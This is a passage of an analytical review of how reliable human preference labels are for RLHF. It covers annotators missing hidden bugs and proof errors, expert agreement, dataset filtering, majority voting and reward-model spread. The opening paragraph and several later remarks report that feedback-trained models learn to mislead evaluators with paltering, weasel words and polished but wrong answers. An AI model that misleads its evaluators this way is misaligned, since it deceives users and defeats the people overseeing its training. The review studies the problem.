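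Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase, but its responses in a marketplace scenario also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These results make the general concern more plausible, but they don't measure how often people fail to notice misleading language.

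### From single verdicts to comparisons

Wen and colleagues' judges rated single outputs, but a simple calculation gives a rough conversion to comparisons. Suppose a judge assesses a correct and a wrong output separately, picks the one she approves of, and tosses a coin if she approves of both or neither. If she approves correct outputs with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, she labels the comparison correctly with probability

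P = 0.5 + (a − b)/2.

For programs before RLHF, a is about 0.66 and b about 0.30, so P is 0.68, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on such labels would learn a reward gap of 0.75. For passages, about half the answers were correct, so P is one minus the error rate. This means 57% to 59% of labels would be correct and the reward gap would be 0.3 to 0.4, close to a tie. After training with the task-specific reward model, the error rate was 58.5%, so about 42% of labels would be correct and the gap would be −0.34, which means the next reward model would favour wrong answers.

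Actual comparisons could go better, because each response can help expose the other's mistakes. An annotator who runs the same input through two programs and gets different outputs knows that at least one is wrong, even if she doesn't know the correct output. This helps only if she tries an input on which the programs differ. If both pass every simple test, she has to choose on some other basis.

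The single-turn debate experiment comes closest to a comparison between two answers about a passage. Parrish and colleagues' crowdworkers saw an argument for each answer and chose correctly about 70% of the time under a 90-second limit. The quotations seem to have provided most of the help, because people who saw them without the arguments did slightly better. However, people wrote these arguments, and a model trained to persuade might write more convincing ones for wrong answers.

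The length of the arguments also affected choices. For every ten extra words in an argument, crowdworkers were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long on average, so length did not favour either. But if a model wrote 50 more words whenever it was wrong, the same effect would cut accuracy from 70% to about 64%.

In many comparisons, neither response is correct. If 35% of a model's programs are correct and two attempts at the same problem succeed or fail independently, both are wrong in 42% of pairs and exactly one is correct in 46%. In practice a model tends to fail repeatedly on hard problems, so the share of pairs with two wrong programs would be higher. An annotator can still prefer the less faulty program, but if she can't find the fault in either, she will probably pick the one that looks better. That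 label doesn't contradict a gold label on correctness, so no count of annotator errors would include it, but it still trains the reward model to favour appearance.

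## Specialists labelling mathematics, science and code

The judges of stories and programs had only minutes to decide. A developer with enough money could instead hire people with degrees in the subject, give them a correct solution and let them work for hours. Researchers have done this for mathematics, but the labels are very expensive, and specialists with a reference solution still disagree about roughly one proof in ten.

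### A wrong step in fluent algebra

Suppose a prompt asks for the smallest value of (x + 1/x)(x + 4/x) when x is positive. One response is four lines long:

1. For positive x, x + 1/x is at least 2.
2. For positive x, x + 4/x is at least 4.
3. The product is therefore at least 2 × 4 = 8.
4. So the smallest value is 8.

The first three lines are true and the fourth is false. The first factor equals 2 only at x = 1, and the second equals 4 only at x = 2, so the product never gets down to 8. Multiplying out the brackets gives x² + 4/x² + 5, whose smallest value is 9, at x = √2.

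An annotator who checks the response line by line finds two standard inequalities and a correct multiplication. If she tries x = 1 or x = 2, she gets 10, which is consistent with the claim that the product is at least 8. To catch the mistake, she has to ask whether both factors can reach their minimum at the same x, and nothing in the response prompts her to. Similarly, the annotator who judged the booking programs had to think of one booking falling inside another. A competing response that multiplies out the brackets and reaches 9 would be correct but look more laborious.

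With an official answer of 9, the annotator would see at once that something is wrong, but she would still have to find the faulty line. A reference helps less when the task is to write a proof, because there is no final number to compare and a valid proof may use a different method from the official one.

Leading models make similar mistakes in the solutions from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how well AI systems check mathematics. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. On another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Human specialists caught both mistakes, but a fairly strong open-weight AI verifier accepted both steps.

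### Two and a half hours per solution

The benchmark contains 200 solutions to 80 recent problems, mostly proofs, from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three models wrote the solutions in 1,860 numbered steps. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. One annotator graded each solution, which then went through three rounds of review.

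Under the strict grading rules, a step failed if it contained a mistake, left out a case, or used a theorem without meeting its conditions. It also failed if it relied on an earlier wrong step, even when its own reasoning was sound.

Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63, though the longest solution took up to four hours. For 200 solutions this comes to 510 hours, which fits the reported total of more than 500 if the 63 minutes cover all three reviews. That is about two and a half hours per solution, or about 16 minutes per step.

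A comparison contains two responses, so checking a comparison this carefully would take about five hours. At that rate, checking one comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would take about 168,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for 84 people. Few of those prompts need nearly this much care, but the calculation shows why developers can collect such labels for a test set and not for most of their training data.

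The AI verifiers in the study caught mistakes most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models, which got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. If people show the same pattern, annotators will need more time to find mistakes as models improve.

If the 63 minutes do cover three reviews, each took about 21 minutes, less than a quarter of the time spent on the original grading. A reviewer working at that speed is probably checking the first annotator's verdicts rather than grading the solution from scratch, and may overlook a flaw the first annotator missed.

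The 1,860 step labels are also far from independent. The published accuracy rates imply that the 780 wrong steps fall in 158 of the 200 solutions, about five in each. Many of these steps are wrong only because they build on an earlier wrong step. An annotator who misplaces the first error can therefore mislabel several steps.

### How often two specialists agree about a proof

Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, measured how often two specialists agreed when grading models' answers to university textbook exercises in six subjects, including topology and probability. The specialists had doctorates in mathematics or comparable qualifications. They saw the problem, a reference solution and the answer in numbered steps, but not which model had written it. One specialist graded 600 answers, and a second graded 180 of them without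 seeing the first one's verdicts.

| What the two specialists judged | Agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is acceptable | 89.4% (κ = 0.77) | 84.9–93.1% |
| Which step fails first, when both reject the answer | 52.8% | 43.2–62.1% |
| The same, counting adjacent steps as agreement | 76.9% | 68.5–84.1% |

The specialists agreed 89.4% of the time, giving opposite verdicts on 19 of the 180 answers. Only one of two opposite verdicts can be right, so their average error rate was at least 5.3%, and higher if they shared any mistakes. Some of the 19 disagreements may have depended on how much justification a proof needs, which is partly a matter of convention, although the annotators had instructions to ignore differences of style.

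The answers were harder to judge than a typical set. Fang and colleagues had an AI grader review every answer eight times, and they drew half of the sample from answers on which the reviews were split, although these made up only about a quarter of the total. Two specialists would therefore probably agree more often on a typical set. They would probably agree less often without a reference solution, which few annotators of preference data have.

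Specialists agreed much less often about where a proof fails. When two specialists name different steps as the first wrong one, at most one of them is right. On answers that both rejected, they therefore named the wrong step at least 24% of the time on average.

Some of these differences are harmless. In the four-line solution above, one grader might mark line 4, which is false, and another might mark line 3, where the argument stops being useful. In about 24% of the jointly rejected answers, the two choices were exactly one step apart, and many of these could be harmless differences of this kind. That explanation is less likely for the 23% where the choices were further apart. In those cases, one specialist may have missed an earlier flaw, judged it unimportant, or objected to a step that was fine.

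Two people can reject the same proof for different reasons, so their agreement doesn't mean that both found the serious flaw. This matters more in comparisons than in pass-or-fail grading, because an annotator who finds flaws in both proofs still has to pick the better one. Her choice depends on which flaws she found and how serious she thinks they are.

The AI grader is cheaper than a second specialist but less reliable. It rejected an answer if any of its eight reviews found an error. Its verdicts agreed with the human ones 85.9% of the time when weighted to match the usual mix of answers, and about 75% of the time in a simple average over the same four groups of answers. The lower figure is probably the fairer one to compare with the specialists' 89.4%, which appears to be an unweighted count from the harder sample. People found a substantive error in 8.7% of the answers the AI grader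 accepted.

### Specialist labels for preference data

Preference datasets require much less work from specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from NVIDIA with more than 40,000 comparisons, drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Three to five annotators labelled each comparison on a six-point scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models.

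| Subset | Extra requirement for annotators | Comparisons | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | Degree in a relevant subject | 4,918 | 0.894 |
| Code | Work experience in software engineering | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | 8,063 | 0.857 |

Weighted κ is a version of kappa that counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Values near 0.9 are very high, but Wang and colleagues calculated them after removing much of the disagreement, so they don't show that specialists rarely disagree about technical answers. They kept only the three annotations of each comparison that were closest to one another, and dropped the comparison if those three still differed by more than two points or if any annotator had called both responses invalid. Wang and colleagues list this filtering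 among the reasons for the high agreement, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

Filtering of this kind can produce agreement even when the labels are random. Suppose five annotators each toss a coin to choose between two responses. At least three must make the same choice, so keeping the three that agree best always leaves three identical labels, and κ across a dataset would be 1. Filtering still inflates agreement on a six-point scale and with fewer than five annotators, but by less.

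The filter can also raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose three annotators label the booking programs, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the bug. Those who notice it rate the clumsy program "better", and the others choose the same rating for the tidy one. A split vote spans four points on the scale, so the filter removes the comparison. The comparison survives if all three miss the bug, which happens 34.3% of the time, or if all three notice it, which happens 2.7% of the time. Among surviving comparisons, 93% of labels favour the buggy program, up from 70% before filtering.

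Wang and colleagues drop comparisons with large disagreements because the task may have been too subjective or annotators may have missed something important. The second reason describes difficulty-dependent error. The filter can remove such a comparison only if at least one annotator noticed what the others missed. If everyone missed it, the comparison stays in the dataset and counts as agreement.

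The nearly equal figures for general, STEM and code comparisons therefore don't show that expertise offset the difficulty of technical material. The lower figure for the multilingual subset doesn't show that its annotators made more mistakes either, because weighted κ depends on how widely the scores are spread, and these annotators, who worked for a different company, gave milder scores. The published spreads imply an average squared difference between two annotators' scores of about 0.83 in the multilingual subset and 0.90 in the STEM subset, so the multilingual annotators were slightly closer together in absolute terms despite their lower κ.

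A better test of the code labels is whether a reward model trained on them can recognise correct code. Wang and colleagues trained one on the code subset alone and tested it on two benchmarks in which the model picks the correct answer from a pair. On the code questions, it was right 65.5% of the time on RM-Bench and 54.8% on JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model trained only on the STEM subset scored higher on the same questions, at 68.5% and 66.7%. The JudgeBench percentages are consistent with a set of only 42 questions. If so, the gap on that benchmark is five answers and could be chance.

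RM-Bench also varies the style of the answers. In its easy comparisons, which cover chat, mathematics and safety as well as code, the correct answer is longer or has more formatting than the wrong one, and in its hard comparisons this is reversed. The reward model trained on code labels got 94.0% of the easy comparisons right but 52.2% of the hard ones, while the one trained on STEM labels got 90.6% of the easy ones and 70.1% of the hard ones right. Giving a large weight to surface features would produce this pattern.

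The reward model could have learned that weight from annotators who missed bugs, but Wang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions were the cause. They had asked annotators to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it was correct. An engineer who sees every bug and follows these instructions may produce much the same labels as one who misses bugs and rewards comments, but hiring better engineers would correct only the labels that result from missed bugs.

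### What running the code reveals

Annotators have much less work to do in judging a program if they can run it. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, built a website where people enter a programming request and vote on the responses of two anonymous models. The site runs both programs and shows the results together, and users can click through a web page or game, edit the code and run it again. Over five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations, some of them from 15 volunteers with programming expertise. The researchers analysed 4,731 votes from longer conversations in which the code had been run.

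A request for a photo gallery illustrates how running code can help people compare it. Both models wrote code that looked reasonable, and it was hard to tell from reading it which was better. When the programs ran, one displayed a working grid of pictures and the other did not. But the analysis excluded votes cast without running the code, and it did not compare how the same people voted with and without running it. The votes therefore can't show how many mistakes running the code prevented.

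They did run such a comparison on AI judges. Fifteen models predicted the human votes, first from the code alone and then with program output or screenshots as well. Thirteen were more accurate with the extra information, and GPT-4o, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Zhuo and colleagues write that the gains were smaller for problem solving, the category closest to the booking programs, but in their own figures 11 of the 15 models gained more there than in game development. Because the voters had also seen the programs run, the result shows that what appeared on screen influenced the votes, but not that the votes were right.

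How much running the code helps depends on what kind of flaw decides the comparison. An annotator can see a broken page layout as soon as the page loads. With the booking bug, running the code shows what the program does with a given input, but the annotator still has to choose an input on which it fails and recognise that the result is wrong.

Suppose an annotator has a 40% chance of choosing an input that exposes the bug, a 50% chance of tracing the program correctly by reading, and a 90% chance of recognising the wrong result. Her chance of detecting the bug is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.18. Running the program makes the second step certain and doubles her chance to 0.36. If annotators who miss the bug pick the better program 30% of the time, the share of correct labels rises from 43% to 55%, and the reward gap moves from −0.30 to 0.21, which puts the better program slightly ahead. If someone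 also gives her an input that exposes the bug, her chance of detecting it rises to 0.9 and the reward gap to 2.59.

These numbers are invented, but the students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues had the same problem, since they could run the code but mostly tried simple inputs. A good test suite helps more than just running the code because it supplies the inputs and the correct outputs. Neither shows whether code is secure or easy to maintain unless someone writes a test for that.

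Mathematics and science have only a partial equivalent. Plotting the product in the four-line solution would immediately show that its minimum is 9, but a plot can't show that a general proof covers every case.

### How many votes a small difference needs

Voters who can run programs may still need a great many votes to separate two models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates the number from the preference margin, which is the winner's share of the votes minus one half. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the standard formula is

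n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4 × margin²) ≈ 2.63 / margin².

Reliably detecting a 60–40 split, which has a margin of 0.10, takes about 263 votes. A 55–45 split takes about 1,050, because halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. Lee found that 41% of the model pairs on BigCodeArena had a margin of 0.10 or less, so separating them would take hundreds or thousands of votes. The site's ten models form 45 pairs, with an average of about 105 votes per pair before discarding ties. That is enough to reliably detect a split of about 66–34, but not a closer one.

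This result compares models, so it gives little evidence about whether people can tell two programs apart. Two models may come out even because each wins half of the prompts by a wide margin. On the general chat site Chatbot Arena, only 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 votes had such small margins, but the sites compared different models on different prompts, so the 41% does not show that running code made voters less decisive.

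The formula also applies to repeated labels for a single comparison. In the earlier example of a well-hidden flaw, 60% of annotators picked the better response. A developer would need about 263 labels for that comparison to show reliably that annotators favour one response over the other, but HelpSteer3-Preference has only three to five per comparison. Reward models can learn from so few labels per comparison because they train on many similar comparisons at once.

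### Experts and non-experts on the same comparisons

None of these studies isolates the effect of expertise. That would require giving the same technical comparisons to experts and non-experts and scoring both groups against gold labels. Pandit et al. and Fang et al. used only well-qualified annotators. Wang et al. changed the annotators and the prompts at the same time, and neither they nor Zhuo et al. checked the human labels against a more reliable standard.

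The closest human evidence remains Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors, in which experts favoured correct answers much more strongly than crowdworkers did. But the questions were not technical, and the difference may be due more to careful reading than to knowledge.

Tests of AI verifiers provide indirect evidence that knowledge matters for checking hard mathematics. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 identified 79% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 identified 44% and Llama 3.3 70B only 10%, although all three accepted at least 94% of the correct ones. Models that were better at solving difficult problems were generally better at finding errors. The researchers suggest that a verifier may need some minimum ability to solve problems before it can check solutions at all. If this is also true of people, an annotator who could not have solved the problem will tend to accept whatever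 she reads, and her choice between two fluent solutions will depend on how they look.

Even a clear advantage for experts could have causes other than expertise. The specialists who graded competition proofs also had official solutions, software, reviewers and far more time than an ordinary annotator. A non-expert who had the official answer of 9 would see that the four-line solution is wrong, while an expert in a hurry might miss the error. A useful experiment would therefore vary expertise, time and access to a reference separately.

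Such an experiment would need about 470 labels from each group, on different comparisons, to detect a rise in correct labels from 60% to 70% with the same reliability as in Lee's formula. At ten minutes per label, each group would need roughly 80 hours, less than a sixth of the time that went into Hard2Verify.

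## Taste and mistakes in datasets with several labels per comparison

Most preference datasets contain no gold labels, so nobody can count their errors directly. A few record several annotators' judgments of the same two responses, which at least shows where people disagreed. A study of two such datasets attributes most of the disagreement to taste. If that is right, developers who treat a minority vote as a mistake are often discarding a legitimate preference.

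### Ten reasons to disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, published the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had released only combined ones. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Annotators could call a tie or rate one response slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA had three to five annotators score each response separately on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, counting a one-point difference between two responses as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

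Diverging preferences are comparisons on which annotators choose opposite responses and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Weighted κ was only 0.27 and 0.39, respectively.

NVIDIA had reported much higher agreement in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), with a weighted κ of 0.79 for helpfulness scores. The two figures measure different things, because a difference between two scores contains the noise in both. Wang and colleagues had also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and filtered the remaining labels much as in HelpSteer3-Preference. About half of all annotations never reached the final dataset, and Zhang and colleagues put the disagreements back.

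To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently sorted 50 more comparisons from each dataset to test whether the categories were clear. Their agreement, measured by κ, was just under 0.6.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity (length and level of detail) | 38% | 44% |
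| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity (how much expertise the response assumes) | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |

The categories overlap. The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset, so a typical diverging comparison had one or two causes.

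Many of the examples leave little room for error. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 words of considerations and 53 words saying that it depends on the person. Another user wanted a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". Annotators can choose differently on these examples without making a mistake. Verbosity is the most common source of disagreement between individuals, but its correlation with helpfulness in the HelpSteer2 scores is only 0.06, which suggests that tastes in length largely cancel out.

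Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than annotator errors, cause most disagreement. This is convincing for open-ended chat. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of diverging comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, or between 5% and 6% of all comparisons in each dataset.

### Mistakes that leave no disagreement

That 5% to 6% is not an annotator error rate, because the category includes both disagreements in which some annotators missed an error in a response and those in which everyone saw it but some thought it unimportant. In one example, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a group of integers. One response recommended Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other recommended the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither algorithm finds generators, so no choice between the responses would have been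 clearly right or clearly wrong.

The researchers also had to infer the causes of disagreement by reading the responses. If the deciding flaw was hard to find, they could miss it too, and would then attribute the disagreement to a difference they did notice. Some disagreements that seem to be about length or formatting may therefore exist only because most annotators overlooked a bug.

The larger problem is that a study of disagreements can't find mistakes that every annotator made. Suppose four annotators label the booking programs, and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing the bug and otherwise picks the tidy program. They disagree 75% of the time, and 24% of the time they all miss the bug and pick the wrong program. If the bug is harder to find and each has only a 10% chance of noticing it, they disagree 34% of the time and all pick the wrong program 66% of the time. The hardest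 flaws to find therefore produce the most wrong labels but less disagreement than moderately hard ones.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of what the taxonomy could be leaving out. Suppose that every error-related disagreement in MultiPref, about 5.5% of the dataset, came from a missed flaw. If each annotator had a 30% chance of noticing such a flaw, all four labels would be wrong on a further 1.8% of comparisons. With a 10% chance, that figure would be 10.5%. The labels alone are not enough to determine which estimate is closer to the truth.

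The choice of prompts also limits the conclusion. Wang and colleagues removed prompts containing code from HelpSteer2 because their annotators lacked the expertise to judge it, and NVIDIA added a code subset only in the successor, HelpSteer3-Preference. More than 95% of the HelpSteer2 prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and the rest mostly asked for summaries or for information from a given text. MultiPref also consists mainly of real user requests, and enough of them are provocative that disputes about refusals and safety are common. The shares for each cause are averages over all of these prompts, so they reflect what divides people in everyday chat. They don't measure how often annotators overlook a wrong step in a proof, and the HelpSteer2 shares exclude most of the code in which annotators might miss a bug.

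Another result from HelpSteer2 suggests that differences in taste do not fully explain disagreement between annotators, even in chat. Annotators scored each response for both correctness and helpfulness, and in the first round of collection, weighted κ was 0.472 for correctness and 0.465 for helpfulness. If people disagreed about helpfulness mostly because their tastes differed, they should have agreed more about correctness, which is largely a question of fact. Annotators may have let their overall impression determine both scores, as Hosking and colleagues suspected their crowdworkers did. The two scores have a correlation of 0.94 in the final dataset, which is consistent with that explanation but also with annotators judging helpfulness mainly by correctness.

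MultiPref could provide a better test, because each comparison has labels from two experts and two crowdworkers. If the errors came from a lack of knowledge, the experts should often agree with each other against the crowdworkers on technical prompts, and do so much less often on requests for gift ideas or poems. The taxonomy pools the two groups, so it doesn't show whether this happens. A more direct test would be to point out the flaw to all the annotators and see who changes their choice.

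### What majority voting does to the reward gap

A reward model should treat a split vote differently from a unanimous one, whatever caused the split. According to the earlier derivation, the two responses should get nearly equal rewards when annotators divide evenly. The reward gap should be 1.10 when they split three to one, and larger when they are unanimous.

Majority voting removes information about how annotators split. A three-to-one vote and a four-to-zero vote produce the same label, and a two-to-two vote produces a tie, which developers usually drop. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A. Training on individual labels gives A a reward lead of 0.41. If the developer takes the majority vote of four annotators and drops the ties, A wins 73% of the remaining majority votes and its lead grows to 0.98.

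The same happens when the majority is wrong. If 30% of annotators pick the better booking program, training on individual labels gives it a reward 0.85 lower than the worse program's. With majority labels, it wins only 11% of the votes that aren't ties, and its reward is 2.05 lower. Majority voting widens the reward gap in favor of whichever response most annotators prefer, so when most annotators make the same mistake, the reward model becomes more confident in it.

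Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using either majority labels or every individual label. On new comparisons, they recorded the probability that each reward model gave to the response it scored higher, so 50% means a tie.

| New comparisons | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
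|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging preferences | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |

The reward model trained on majority labels favored one response about as strongly when annotators' preferences diverged as when they agreed. On diverging preferences, it gave one response a 79.8% probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4, far from a tie. The probability was higher, at 82.0%, on the MultiPref comparisons where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, though there were only 74 of these.

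Training on every label narrowed the reward gaps, as expected, but the reward models still did not score diverging preferences as near-ties. On MultiPref, the gap fell to about 0.7 for both agreed and diverging preferences.

The derivation fails here because it assumes that the reward model has fitted the labels of the comparison in question. The test comparisons were new, so the reward model had to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree. It could do this to some extent for ties, probably because tied responses tend to resemble each other. But a long answer and a short one differ visibly in length whether or not annotators agree about them.

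The reward model trained on every label seems to have learned how often annotators disagree overall, but not which comparisons they disagree on. On MultiPref, its average confidence was 64.7%, and it predicted 64.8% of individual labels correctly. The reward model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 76.2% but predicted only 66.3% correctly. Training on individual labels therefore corrects overconfidence on average, but a developer still can't use small reward gaps to find the comparisons that divide annotators.

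### Rewards with a spread

A single score per response can't represent disagreement well, because a small difference between two scores could mean either that everyone is nearly indifferent or that people have strong but opposite preferences. To distinguish these cases, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response.

In one version, the reward for each response follows a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. An annotator's opinion depends on the difference between one draw from each distribution. She reports a tie if the difference is less than 0.5 in either direction, a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference if it is beyond 1.5. During training, the model adjusts μ and σ until the predicted shares of these answers match those among the actual annotators. A correction accounts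 for people's tendency to give similar responses similar rewards.

Suppose the mean reward of response A is 0.3 higher than that of B, and the rewards are independent. If σ is 0.2 for both, about 76% of annotators call a tie and nearly all the others slightly prefer A. If σ is 1, only 27% call a tie, while 44% prefer A and 29% prefer B. A model that predicts only the means would make the same prediction in both cases.

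Zhang and colleagues compared methods using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen diverging comparison as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. For the Bradley–Terry models, they treated a smaller reward gap as a sign of disagreement.

On MultiPref, AUROC was 0.46 for the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels and 0.62 for the model that predicted means and standard deviations. On HelpSteer2, the best method, which predicted how many annotators would give each of the five scores, had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.48 or 0.49 for the Bradley–Terry models. The new methods predicted which response people preferred about as well as the old ones did. But the training method matters. An earlier method that also predicted means and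 standard deviations, but ignored ties and the strength of preferences, predicted only 53% of MultiPref labels correctly.

With an AUROC of 0.65, the method still ranks a diverging comparison below an agreed one about a third of the time. It also doesn't show why annotators disagreed. Ideally, it would predict a wide spread both for two poems in different styles and for the booking programs, where the annotators who noticed the bug strongly preferred one program and the others preferred the tidy one. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive comparisons from RLHF training or handling them separately, so that the language model doesn't learn to serve only one group of users. This makes sense for the poems, but removing the booking comparison would also remove the only labels that reflected the bug. If every annotator had missed the bug, the predicted spread would be narrow and the comparison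 would stay in the data.

### Reward models as judges of the labels

Other researchers have tried to estimate directly how many labels in existing datasets are wrong. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) examined Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two responses. Eight high-scoring reward models compared the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. All eight agreed with the human label on 37.1% of comparisons, only one to three agreed on 18.7%, and none agreed on 7.1%. Yeh and colleagues describe the last two groups, which make up more than 25% of the dataset, as having low or no agreement, and they take this as a sign of unreliable labels.

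In a small human check of this result, three annotators reviewed 160 comparisons, 40 from each level of agreement with the committee. They could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The more reward models agreed with the original label, the more often the annotators did too. Where no reward model agreed with the label and most annotators opposed it, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to plain mislabelling. The 64% applies only within the 7.1% of the data where the whole committee rejected the label, so this mislabelling accounts for less than 5% of the dataset. The rest of the 25% includes subjective questions, different ideas of what counts as helpful, and pairs of equally bad responses.

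The clear mistakes were also easy to see. One user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities. The original annotator chose a response that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. The annotator probably misread the conversation or clicked the wrong button. Mistakes like this belong in an error count, but they don't depend on how hard the comparison is.

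A committee of reward models is unlikely to find difficulty-dependent errors because the models were trained on earlier preference labels, some from people and some from AI. If the annotators who wrote those labels tended to miss hidden bugs and reward tidy code, the reward models may do the same. Suppose 100 annotators compare the booking programs, 30 notice the bug, and the other 70 choose the tidy program. If all eight reward models also score the tidy program higher, the committee would flag the 30 correct labels as unreliable and accept the 70 wrong ones.

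Adding more reward models doesn't solve this if they share the same weakness. If eight reward models each had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, all eight would be wrong about the same comparison less than once in 10,000 times. But reward models trained on similar data are far from independent, so all eight could make the same mistake. Yeh and colleagues call these models "gold reward models", but their verdicts can't be treated as ground truth, even when they are unanimous.

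A newer estimate for the same dataset is higher. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns a low probability. It flagged 39.0% of the samples in HH and 47.8% in SHP, a dataset based on votes for Reddit comments. In three other datasets, it flagged between 1.4% and 6.1%.

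The large difference may come from the method rather than the labels. Pan and colleagues study reward models that judge each response by itself. They seem to have counted each response separately, because their 321,600 HH samples are about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset's training set. But "chosen" and "rejected" describe a response only relative to the other one in its pair. If annotators always pick the better of two independently written responses, a response that is better than 60% of the alternatives still loses 40% of its comparisons, each time correctly. A checker that sees only this response would predict a win and flag every loss. Across responses of all qualities, such a checker would flag 25% of the labels, although all of them are correct. If it couldn't judge quality accurately, it would flag more, up to half.

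Cleanlab's rule is more complicated than this, and Pan and colleagues say little about how they applied it, but the explanation fits their results. The two datasets with very high estimates record which of two responses people favoured, while the three with low estimates also provide absolute scores, for quality or for severity of harm.

Low estimates can also be misleading. Cleanlab can find labels that don't fit the general pattern in a dataset, but if annotators consistently miss the same kind of flaw, their mistakes are part of the pattern. Pan and colleagues treat the three datasets with few flagged labels as nearly clean and use them to test their own method. One of the three, the original HelpSteer, had a single annotator per response. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a similar limit, because it assumes that correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones across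 similar responses.

### The same people, asked in a different way

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) provides some evidence against two expectations about annotator disagreement. The first is that if disagreement comes from stable tastes, the same people should disagree about the same responses whenever someone asks them. The second is that if it comes from flaws that are hard to find, the same comparisons should keep producing disagreement.

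One study used 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data and 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course, with two annotators for each comparison. Each annotator labelled the same material twice, once by rating each response separately from 1 to 5 and once by looking at both responses and picking one or neither.

Overall agreement between the two annotators was similar in both formats, with a weighted κ of 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons. But they disagreed on mostly different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the annotators' scores were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items.

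The annotators weren't very consistent with themselves either. The preference implied by a person's ratings matched their direct choice 60% of the time, counting "neither" as a third option. Two different people's direct choices matched 59% of the time. The difference is somewhat clearer in kappa, which was 0.50 for the same person across formats and 0.40 for two people making direct choices. Stable personal taste should have produced a much larger difference.

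The study didn't repeat the same format with the same people, so ordinary inconsistency, rather than the format, could explain some or all of the low overlap. If every ambiguous item had a 25% chance of producing a large disagreement each time two people labelled it, whatever the format, the overlap would be 0.25. In either case, one round of labels doesn't reliably show which comparisons are contentious, and a filter that drops those with the largest disagreements will remove comparisons partly at random.

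### Labels without a settled preference

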